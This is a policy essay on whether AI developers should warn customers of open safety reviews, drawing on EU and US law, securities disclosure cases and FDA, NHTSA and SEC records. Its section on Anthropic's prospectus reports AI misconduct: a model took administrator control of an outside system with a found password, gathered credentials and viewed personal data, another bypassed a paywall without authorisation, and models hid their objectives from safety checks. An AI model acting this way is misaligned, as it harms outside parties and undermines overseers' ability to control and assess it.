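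Most of the EU AI Act's reporting duties require businesses to inform their suppliers or the authorities. Under Article 26(5), a clinic that suspected its AI tool posed a risk would have to tell the software company and the authorities, and stop using the tool. The software company would not have to tell its other clinics that it was investigating the complaint. Article 20 would require it to inform them once it had reason to think the tool broke the Act and took corrective action.

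Article 73 can require a provider to tell the regulator before it repairs a system. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that a provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate promptly. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis before informing the authorities. This preserves evidence. The provider can still warn its customers in the meantime, but the article does not require it to.

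The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, lists building public trust among the aims of these reports. The reports may well help regulators, but it is less clear how they will build trust among people who never see them.

The American state laws are narrower still. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, so it would almost certainly not cover a tool that booked one heart attack patient for the following week. The law might still help customers, because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A developer that promised review notices in its framework could perhaps be fined for breaking that promise. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they scored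 left important decisions to the developer's discretion, and that the legal definition of a violation was unclear.

#### What a contract could add

The amended AI Act leaves more room for private agreements. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the amending law, on EUR-Lex, will require the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. This duty probably doesn't cover a fault still under review, because the fault is not yet known. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information the provider needs in order to comply.

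The software company could ask for a clause like this:

> If we open a safety review that could affect medical messages, we will tell you within three working days and recommend any precaution we can. You may pass the precaution on to your customers immediately.

The last sentence matters to the clinic because if the software company had to keep the whole notice confidential, it could change its own tool but couldn't ask the receptionists to read messages about chest pain.

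### Large customers and small ones

A bank or a cloud platform might negotiate a contract clause for private notice, but a five-person software company is unlikely to get one. The large customers could then move their work to another model before other users crowded onto it, or trade on the news before other investors heard it.

Something like this happened with Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's data. Google's researchers told Intel and other chipmakers in June 2017. Intel informed a limited group of companies, including some of the largest cloud providers, while many smaller ones learned of the flaws only when they became public in January 2018. The technology chief of Joyent, one of the smaller providers, complained that others had gotten a six-month head start. Intel also left out the US government, and later told Congress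 that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws.

Supporters can reply that O'Brien and colleagues sort customers by the harm a failure could do, not by how much they spend. The software company would then belong in the first group despite its size. But the developer has to know what the tool does, and it may not know about a company that buys through a cloud platform. Developers could let any business register a safety-critical use for free, and require platforms to forward notices to registered customers the same day.

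That would reduce the unfairness without removing it. A small company that registered would still need someone to read the notice and a second model to switch to. But if the developer waited to tell everyone at once, the small company would hear no sooner, and the clinics that depend on better-prepared companies would lose their protection.

### Leaks

Private notices also leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a notice sent to 10 companies would have about a 90% chance of staying secret. With 100 companies, the chance would fall to about 37%. The 1% is only an illustration, but a developer with thousands of business customers can't tell them all about a jailbreak and expect it to stay private.

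The companies that knew about Meltdown and Spectre had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but they published on 3 January, after journalists and outside programmers had begun to work out the flaws, partly from changes to the Linux operating system. Some companies had to rush out their fixes. Still, they had kept the flaws secret for about seven months, which gave the largest suppliers time to prepare fixes that most people received within days or weeks.

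Developers can limit the damage from a leak by putting less in the notice. A dependent business rarely needs the wording of a jailbreak. If a private warning to Fable 5's customers to test Opus 4.8 had leaked, Anthropic would have been embarrassed and attackers would have learned that a weakness might exist, but not how to use it. The full details could go to the few people who needed them to fix the fault. For faults that attackers can't exploit, such as the clinic's, a leak would mostly mean that the public found out sooner.

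### Reports that go nowhere

A regulator may receive a report and do nothing with it. CPSC had Fisher-Price's count of 14 deaths for more than a year before it publicly named the Rock 'n Play. An AI regulator might also lack the staff to understand a report or the power to act on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system. American state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but give officials no power to halt a running system. California could therefore learn about a dangerous model within 24 hours but have to look for another law to restrict it.

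Kolt and colleagues accept that the recipients of reports may lack the capacity to respond. They want governments to build up technical skill and legal authority, and to choose recipients that can keep information secure and act independently. These steps are sensible but slow. It would be quicker to set a deadline for the regulator as well, as security researchers do for software makers. If the regulator had neither cleared the system nor acted after 90 days, the developer would have to tell users that the review was still open. The Cyber Resilience Act has a weaker safeguard against inaction by the manufacturer, allowing the response team to warn users itself.

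The Fable 5 case suggests that a regulator can also act too fast for customers. Officials heard about the jailbreak the day before they issued the order, as this position recommends, but dependent businesses did not. If the businesses had been told at the same time, they would have had about a day to prepare instead of 69 minutes.

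## The view that standing warnings are enough

A developer could also warn customers once, before they start, that any model may give wrong answers, change or become unavailable, and then say nothing about individual reviews. Large developers already give some warnings of this kind. OpenAI's retirement policy makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns, and Anthropic says it may change the classifiers around a model whose weights stay fixed. But nobody seems to have argued publicly that such warnings make review notices for AI unnecessary. The reasoning has to be borrowed from American securities law, under which companies publish long lists of risks and can usually keep quiet about an investigation.

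### Why one warning might be enough

A standing warning reaches customers while they still have time to plan. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. A business that had set up a fallback on the Tuesday didn't need a notice on the Friday. The notice might also have come too late for a business that had ignored the general warning, because it would have had only a day to set up a fallback. A fallback also works whatever makes the model unavailable, such as a jailbreak, a government order or a flood in a data centre.

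A general warning avoids most of the problems with the other three approaches. It can't turn out to be a false alarm, it gives attackers no useful information, and a five-person software company can read it as early as a bank can. The developer never has to decide which complaint is serious enough to announce. Responsibility falls on the businesses that use the model, which usually know much more than the developer about what would happen if it failed.

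This argument is persuasive about losing a model but much less so about wrong answers. The clinic can prepare for a withdrawal once, by deciding who will take the calls. To guard against misjudged messages, a receptionist would have to spend an hour checking them every working day, or about 250 hours a year. If the developer sent a review notice and finished its inquiry in ten working days, the checking would take only ten hours. The clinic would be less safe for the rest of the year, but it might actually do the checking. A standing warning also can't identify which past work to recheck, such as the clinic's bookings since 3 March.

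### What American companies must tell investors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) disclosure rules for companies, covers risk factors. A company must discuss, in plain English, the material factors that make its shares risky, and the rule discourages it from listing risks that any company could face. *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026) traces the rule to 1964 guidance for companies selling "speculative" shares. The SEC made risk-factor disclosure compulsory for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005.

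Item 103, on legal proceedings, requires a company to describe material lawsuits under way, apart from routine ones, and any it knows a government authority is contemplating.

Both rules depend on what counts as material. The Supreme Court's test, which Ormsbee and colleagues date to a ruling about fifty years ago, is whether the missing fact would very probably have mattered to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to buying and selling shares. For an event that may never happen, the Court considers both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

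A user deciding whether to take a precaution does a similar calculation with their own losses instead of the company's, and can get a very different answer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model underrates urgent messages, and that a real fault would cost it $50 million in settlements and lost business. The expected cost is $5 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so for a company of that size the expected cost would be about 0.03% of one quarter's revenue. Few investors would care about a loss that small, but a 10% chance of the fault would matter a great deal to a patient with chest pain.

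### Why an investigation can stay private

American companies have to disclose material information only when a specific rule requires it or when omitting it would make their other statements misleading. The rules requiring them to disclose investigations are narrow, as *Richman v. Goldman Sachs* (2012) illustrates.

In July 2009, SEC staff sent Goldman Sachs a Wells notice, a letter saying they intended to recommend charges against it, over a mortgage investment it had sold. Goldman had told investors in general terms that it was receiving government inquiries, but it did not mention the notice, and the SEC sued the following April. Shareholders argued that Goldman should have disclosed the notice. A federal judge in New York disagreed, because the notice showed only what the staff wanted to do, and the SEC's commissioners decide whether to bring a case. Under Item 103, the SEC's rule on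 disclosing legal proceedings, an investigation is not a pending proceeding until an agency makes known that it is contemplating a case.

That is one trial judge's ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it. But it shows how late in an investigation a company can stay silent. The equivalent at the developer of the clinic's model would be a team of engineers who had written up the fault and were waiting for a manager to sign the report.

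In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court further reduced the legal risk of staying silent. Moab, an investor, complained that Macquarie had never discussed an international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, which threatened demand for a heavy fuel oil stored in Macquarie's tanks. The Court unanimously held that private investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. They can still sue over a half-truth. To illustrate the difference, the Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

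The SEC can still act against a company that omits something it has to disclose. Buyers in a public offering can also sue if the company's registration statement left out required information, so a company has more reason to be thorough when it first sells shares than in later annual reports. Since December 2023, public companies have had four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material. No similar rule covers safety reviews of AI models.

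### How a true warning becomes misleading

Suppose the developer of the clinic's model publishes this risk factor in January, before anyone has complained:

> Our models could misjudge the urgency of medical messages, which could harm patients and our reputation.

In March, its own tests reproduce the error in a tenth of similar messages. If it prints the same sentence again in April, every word is still true, but a reader will assume that the error has not happened yet. An honest version would be:

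> Our models have misjudged the urgency of some medical messages, and we are investigating how often this happens.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has allowed two large cases about this kind of warning to proceed. The first was against Alphabet, Google's parent company. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. It fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the court held that a company can mislead investors by warning that a risk could materialise when it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports, but this did not persuade the judges. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

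The second case was against Facebook, now Meta, which had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. According to Ormsbee and colleagues, who represent investors in cases like this, the court held in 2023 that shareholders had adequately alleged that Facebook presented the risk as hypothetical when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused users' data. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed the appeal about two weeks later without deciding the case, so the ruling stands in nine states, including California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. Other courts may be more lenient. The Sixth Circuit, which covers four states further east, concluded in 2015 that risk factors concern the future and that investors don't read them as an account of past problems.

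Both of the Ninth Circuit's rulings concerned events that the companies allegedly knew about. A developer with one unconfirmed complaint from a clinic doesn't know whether its model has a fault, so it could still write that the model "could" have one. The rule therefore gives investors something closer to a finding notice than a review notice. It might do more when the warning is about investigations themselves, since "We may face government investigations" is a half-truth if one is already open. However, the judge in the Goldman case did not object to general wording about inquiries.

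The clinic can't rely on any of this, because it has bought no shares. Consumer protection law gives it some protection, since the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a misleading omission as a deceptive practice. According to Ormsbee and colleagues, Facebook paid $5 billion to the FTC under that law for its conduct over Cambridge Analytica, and $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission under securities law.

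### What Anthropic told investors, and what customers already knew

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 shows how much a standing warning can contain. Nolan counted about 94 pages on risk out of roughly 300, while CBS News counted 93 out of 335 in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of the warnings describe things that had already happened, roughly as the Ninth Circuit requires. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

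Several of the items would interest customers as much as investors, so it matters whether customers had heard about them elsewhere. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, calls the intrusions during cybersecurity tests "previously undisclosed", but Anthropic had disclosed all four incidents by 9 September. Some details may have been new, such as sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

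| Item in the prospectus | Had customers been able to learn of it? | What could they do with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four intrusions into outside systems during tests | Yes, from Anthropic, between 30 July and 9 September | Restrict what Claude agents can reach |
| The FTC's demand for information | Yes, from the FTC, about two weeks earlier | Little, without knowing which product or fault it concerns |
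| A pause of more than a month before training a new model | Apparently not | Nothing, since nobody was using the model |
| Possible government restrictions | Yes, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared in June | Arrange a second supplier |

#### The intrusions

Almazora gives some detail about one of them. An early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then gathered more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic wrote that it had notified everyone affected and had since suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training.

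This is useful to a business that gives Claude access to its own passwords. But a business that waited for the prospectus would have learned of the first incident almost three months after Anthropic disclosed it. The day before the filing, Anthropic separately disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall to collect publicly available voter counts for Georgia without a person's authorisation. So Anthropic was using faster channels to disclose individual incidents, and the prospectus was mostly a way to collect them for investors.

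#### The FTC's demand

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that the FTC had sent it a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. CBS News had already reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), that the FTC had confirmed the demands in mid-October and that they were part of an inquiry begun in the summer.

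This comes close to a review notice, because an authority was asking about the safety of products in use and had reached no conclusion. It also supports the securities model, which produced a specific disclosure as well as a general warning. Anthropic may have disclosed more because buyers can sue if a prospectus omits required information. But the disclosure is too broad for a customer to act on. The clinic would not learn whether the FTC was interested in medical messages, or whether a receptionist should start reading them. The most practical hint came from Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026), which reported Anthropic's warning that the inquiry could change how the company designs its models. A software company could take that as a reason to keep its tests ready.

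#### The training pause

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next large model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. Investors had a clear reason to want this information, but it was almost useless to the clinic, whose tool ran on an existing model. The 10% chance of a fault, by contrast, might matter to the clinic and be immaterial to investors.

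#### Government restrictions

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". In June, Fortune had already pointed out that investors had to consider whether the company's valuation allowed for the government switching off its main product overnight. Customers who lost Fable 5 that month knew from experience what the government could do, and could see the case for a second supplier without reading the filing.

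The most important warning for anyone who depends on safety reviews may be a technical one from Anthropic. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports. If that happens, a review that finds nothing will be weaker evidence that a model is safe, and customers might reasonably keep this in mind when a developer clears its own product.

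### Shorter warnings, or a second set

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks companies' risk factor disclosures have become excessive. In a February 2026 speech (Atkins 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*), he recalled that when he supported extending them to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". They are now among the longest sections of an annual report, and he described them as "written by lawyers for lawyers". In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten them by requiring a summary whenever the section ran past fifteen pages, but many companies kept the long version and added a summary.

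Companies have good reason to write so much, because a detailed warning can help them defend against a lawsuit. Atkins suggested two remedies. Someone, perhaps the SEC, could publish one list of risks that apply to nearly every company, as "general terms and conditions" for investing, and each company would then add only the risks specific to it. Or the SEC could protect companies from liability for leaving out the effects of publicised events that are likely to affect most companies.

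The first idea would adapt fairly well to AI. Developers could agree on one page of faults that all models share, such as invented facts and narrow jailbreaks, and each could publish a short list of problems specific to its own models. A customer comparing two suppliers would see the differences at once. The shared page would also fit Anthropic's argument that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

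Ormsbee and colleagues object that Atkins does not explain what happens when a common risk threatens one company in an unusual way. They ask whether Facebook could have escaped liability by treating the misuse of data as a general hazard. An AI developer could similarly treat a serious fault as covered by the warning that "models make mistakes". They also complain that Atkins judges importance from the company's point of view, when the legal test is what a reasonable investor would want to know. Users are in a worse position than investors, since neither standard is based on what users would want to know.

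Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus covers what AI could cost shareholders but leaves out how Anthropic's products could harm other people. It presents even harms such as lost jobs and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes that the company also file a separate "Public Risk Statement" for people who aren't investors.

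Chakravorti's argument is partly legal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law requires the company to report periodically on how it has served those people, and he complains that its disclosures describe effort rather than results. To show what the new statement might contain, he compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in research with Oxfam. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising.

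The statement would have to report who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. At the clinic, telling receptionists to check the tool's work achieves nothing if they can't see the original message or change a booking the tool has made.

But some of Chakravorti's examples show how hard it would be to keep such a document specific. He mentions people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. Claude harmed none of them. If a statement covered everything AI has done to anyone, readers couldn't find the part that concerns them, which is also the main fault of risk factors.

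A public risk statement would also be a standing warning. Delaware requires companies to give stockholders the existing report only once every two years. Anthropic could promise a more frequent statement and include in it a list of open safety reviews, like the FDA's quarterly list of potential signals. Chakravorti does not ask for that, but without it, nobody would have learned about the jailbreak in June from the statement until long after Fable 5 was back.

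### Who uses the silence, and who reads the warnings

Under the securities model, a few people know about an investigation while everyone else has only a general warning. For *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2021), Terrence Blackburne and three colleagues obtained the SEC's previously non-public records of every investigation it closed between 2000 and 2017. Companies had initially disclosed only 19% of them, even though the investigations tended to come before a material decline in the company's performance, so shareholders would have had good reason to want to know.

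Some insiders seem to have used the information. In the undisclosed investigations that ended worst, Blackburne and colleagues found a marked increase in share sales by the company's executives and directors, who avoided substantial losses by selling. The pattern doesn't prove that any one person broke the law, since an executive may sell for other reasons or know only that the business is doing badly. But it is hard to explain as chance, and it is strongest in the cases where the information was most valuable.

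These were mainly inquiries into possible violations of securities law, so they may not be a good guide to reviews of AI models. The temptation to trade could be similar, though. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its staff will sometimes know before the public does that a review of a major model is going badly. Insider trading law forbids them to trade on such material information, as it did the executives in the study. A public review notice would remove their advantage and also warn users.

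Supporters of standing warnings can reply that the filings often do contain the information, for anyone who reads them. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested how well investors read them. They compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones and measured how much the wording had changed. Most companies reused most of their text. Those that changed it a lot tended to do worse afterwards, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

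An investor who bought shares in companies whose public reports changed little, and bet against those whose reports changed a lot, would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjustment for general market movements, which is a very large return. Share prices hardly moved when the altered reports came out, but they did move over the following months as the bad news emerged in other ways. Most investors had evidently missed the changes or not understood them.

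In one of the examples, the medical company Baxter filed an annual report in February 2010 with new wording about its dealings with the FDA over its Colleague infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. The share price barely reacted. At the start of May, the FDA ordered the company to recall about 200,000 of the pumps. A hospital could have learned from the February report that the trouble was getting worse, but only by comparing it with the previous year's, which hospitals don't normally do.

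Anthropic's prospectus changed much faster. One week after the first version, the company filed an amendment to the risk factors. According to Rijo, the new wording said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would bring extra safety rules into effect. Anyone who read the risk factors carefully on 26 October and didn't check them again would have missed this. By 17 November the company had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

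Reading such warnings even once is a lot to ask. The warnings section of Anthropic's S-1 filing runs to 69,800 words by the count Chakravorti cites, or nearly five hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that although "the parts that count still count", such documents are mostly repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read.

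Software may make this easier than it was in 2014. The scheduling company could have a program compare each new version of a developer's terms and filings with the last, and use a model to find any changes about medical messages. An engineer could set this up in an afternoon, and it would probably catch a sentence like the one in Anthropic's amendment, though it would not detect an open review that the developer had decided not to mention.

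## How often an open review ends in action, and what early notice is worth

People who want users told early tend to assume that an open review means something is probably wrong, while people who want to wait assume that most reviews come to nothing. These assumptions can be checked against regulators' records in three fields. Action follows about three quarters of the drug signals that the FDA lists and resolves, about half of US vehicle investigations and perhaps a fifth of securities investigations. But "action" can mean anything from a new line on a drug's label to a court case.

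### Drugs

The FDA's quarterly list of potential signals gives the best figures, because the agency names each drug before it reaches a decision. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) counted 603 signals listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them (68.5%). It took regulatory action on 322 of the resolved signals (78.0%).

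The 78% leaves out 190 signals that were still open. The overall rate will be 53% if the FDA acts on none of them and 85% if it acts on all of them. So a listing leads to action more often than not, although the action can take years. The FDA had resolved 372 of the 399 signals that were at least three years old.

The action was usually mild. All but three of the 322 cases included a label change, and 59 led to a Drug Safety Communication or another public message. A patient who saw a drug listed would usually have been right to expect a new warning rather than the drug's withdrawal.

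Dhodapkar and colleagues also checked whether other research supported the FDA's decisions. They took the 82 signals listed in 2014 and 2015, of which the FDA had resolved 76, and found 1,712 relevant publications. About 70% of these were reports on one or a few patients, which can't show that a drug caused anything. The researchers counted an action as corroborated only if a stronger type of study found a significant link in the same direction (Schneider, 2022, *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*). They found relevant research on 57 of the resolved signals, and it corroborated the FDA's action for 17 (29.8%). The FDA's Sentinel programme, which searches health records for drug risks, had published relevant assessments of four signals and corroborated none.

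The other 40 signals may still have pointed to real risks. A rare side effect may never get a large study, and FDA staff can see full case reports, confidential trial data and the decisions of foreign regulators. But Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, told Schneider that his team found no record of other evidence behind most of the label changes. An outsider therefore can't tell how often the FDA was right and how often it was just being careful. The 78% measures how often the agency acts, and adding a sentence to a label probably requires less evidence than recalling a car.

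### Vehicles

*Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) covers the defect investigations that NHTSA opened or closed between January 2009 and May 2021. Of the 577 that NHTSA closed, 309 (54%) led to at least one recall.

That figure covers every type of investigation, and preliminary evaluations made up 340 of the 577. From these totals alone, the share of preliminary evaluations that ended in a recall could be between 21% and 91%. NHTSA also closes some preliminary evaluations by upgrading them to an engineering analysis, so a recall may come later under a different case number. The 309 may also include a few investigations that checked on an earlier recall rather than causing one.

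Half of the investigations closed within 212 days. Preliminary evaluations averaged 203 days and engineering analyses 539. In 290 of the 577, the manufacturer had started a recall before NHTSA closed the case, so many owners presumably heard about the fault from the manufacturer first. A notice at the start of an investigation is useful mainly in the months before that recall.

Much of the delay comes before a review notice could go out. The median time from the first complaint about a fault to the opening of an investigation was 567 days.

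Recent investigations have been slower. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) describes an audit of some investigations from 2018 and 2019. In the sample, preliminary evaluations were open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of a year. NHTSA's deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, replied that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before it holds a manufacturer to account. The 290 early recalls partly support her reply.

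The absence of an investigation is also weak evidence that a car is safe. From April 2025 to March 2026 there were 1,008 recalls in the United States but only 38 new investigations, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. Investigations closed between 2009 and 2021 averaged about 1.6 recalls each. At that rate, 38 investigations would account for about 60 recalls, so manufacturers must have started most of the rest without a public investigation.

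### Securities

The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can only roughly estimate what share end in enforcement action. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it filed 456 enforcement actions, 303 of them "standalone" cases, a category that excludes follow-up proceedings and actions over late filings. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC also closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case, a figure it had not disclosed in earlier years. Dividing 303 by the sum of 303 and 1,095 gives about 22%.

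This isn't a true success rate, because one investigation can produce several cases, and the cases filed and the matters closed that year did not necessarily open at the same time. The year was also unusual. The SEC's statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), describes an "unprecedented rush" to bring cases before the presidential inauguration.

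An older source supports a similar estimate. In the 2019 draft of their study of undisclosed SEC investigations, Blackburne and colleagues matched 3,948 investigations to listed companies over a period that covered 87,122 company-years (one company for one year). They cite other research in which enforcement actions typically concern less than 1% of company-years. Here that would be fewer than about 871, so at most about 22% of the investigations ended in enforcement. They could not calculate the rate directly because the SEC declined to give them the outcomes.

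The rate also depends heavily on the agency's policy. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) shows total SEC actions falling from 784 in fiscal 2023 to 456 in fiscal 2025. In the six months to March 2026, the SEC brought only five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, the fewest for the first half of a fiscal year in at least 16 years, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*. Better corporate conduct is unlikely to explain such a large drop in three years. The counts were hard to interpret even before the decline. Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, reviewed fifteen years of them and called them "deeply flawed".

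Still, the SEC apparently chose to investigate companies with real problems, including many that it never charged. Blackburne and colleagues found that a year after an investigation opened, the median company's shares had done 5.73% worse than the market, and after two years 9.35% worse. Most of these investigations were secret at the start, so publicity can't explain much of the decline.

### Why these rates don't carry over to AI

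Nobody publishes a register of AI safety reviews, so there is no total from which to calculate the share that end in action. The public cases from 2025 and 2026 can't replace that total, because they leave out any review that ended without public notice.

Borrowing a rate from another field doesn't work either, because the rate depends on when the count begins. Between 1992 and 2010, the SEC closed about 45% of its preliminary inquiries without opening a formal investigation, according to Blackburne and colleagues. If the same share applied in 2025, enforcement would follow about 12% of preliminary inquiries, compared with 22% of investigations. An AI developer has even more freedom to decide when a review begins. Almost none of its reviews will lead to action if it calls every complaint a review, but almost all of them might if it waits until its engineers have reproduced the fault.

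AI corrections also vary widely in the work and disruption they cause. A developer can tighten a filter quickly and without taking the model away from anyone, so AI reviews could end in some kind of action as often as drug signals do. Withdrawals are probably much rarer. The clinic needs to know both rates, because a stricter filter might affect a few messages, while a withdrawal would stop its scheduling tool.

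A developer that reviews its own model loses money if it finds a serious fault, so it might act less often than a regulator would on the same evidence.

Developers could fill part of this gap themselves by putting their record in each notice:

> We closed 60 reviews last year. In 41 we changed a filter or retrained the model, in 2 we withdrew it, and in 17 we changed nothing.

A customer could see from this that reviews usually lead to some change, but only about one in thirty leads to a withdrawal. It would also give outsiders the start of a register.

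### What a notice is worth to one business

Even a small chance of withdrawal can justify a precaution if the precaution is cheap enough. Take an invented business that would lose $400,000 if its model vanished without warning. It can prepare a substitute for $15,000, which would avoid three quarters of that loss, or $300,000. If p is the chance of withdrawal, the expected gain from preparing is:

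$300,000 × p − $15,000

This is zero when p is 5%. Above that, the business should prepare.

Suppose the chance of a withdrawal in any given month is 0.5%, and every withdrawal follows a review notice sent that month. The chance of withdrawal after each notice is then 2% if the developer sends a notice one month in four, and 10% if it sends one every twenty months on average.

| What the business hears | Chance of withdrawal that month | Expected saving from preparing | Net gain after paying $15,000 |
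|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the developer never sends notices | 0.5% | $1,500 | −$13,500 |
| A notice from a developer that sends many | 2% | $6,000 | −$9,000 |
| A notice from a developer that sends few | 10% | $30,000 | $15,000 |

In the second row, the notice is accurate and the risk is four times as high as usual, but the business should still do nothing. If every notice is like that, the notices are worth nothing to this business. In the third row, each notice is worth $15,000. One arrives every twenty months on average, so they are worth about $750 a month. That is modest for one customer, but a developer may have thousands of customers.

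The result is sensitive to the assumptions, including how much time the business has to prepare. If it had a day and could avoid only a quarter of the loss, it would need a 15% chance of withdrawal to break even, so the notice in the third row would no longer be worth acting on. Fable 5's customers had 69 minutes, which is probably too little time to prepare anything that costs $15,000.

A smaller business might also have much less to lose. If the loss were $40,000 and a substitute still cost $15,000, preparing would save money on average only if the chance of withdrawal were above 50%. A five-person software company in that position could sensibly ignore nearly every notice.

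The assumption most favorable to notices is that the business prepares for one month at a time, but a substitute doesn't stop working when the month ends. If it stays usable for a year, the relevant risk is the chance of at least one withdrawal in twelve months, which is about 5.8%. Preparing in January without any notice would then gain about $2,500 on average. This supports the view that standing warnings are enough, but the gain is small, and the cost of retesting the substitute whenever either model changed could easily cancel it.

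The calculation above covers only the loss of a model. A notice about wrong answers needs a separate one that uses the chance that the fault is real instead of the chance that the model is withdrawn. That chance is probably higher, and the precaution can take as little effort as having a receptionist read some messages.

### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

The $400,000 figure is the hardest to check, because customers rarely lose a major model suddenly. The best-studied case is Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted from 31 March to 28 April, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers. The block was sudden enough for economists to treat it as a natural experiment.

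An early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It measured how often they published a release, a version of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day is normally about 2.4%. In Italy, it fell by about half for the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, also rose, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time getting around the block.

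However, the 50% figure applies to one rare event over two days. Even in that first version, broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and adds Spain to the comparison. It covers the four working days on either side of the weekend when the block began. The new paper finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of code people produced, but Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.42%, or about a third.

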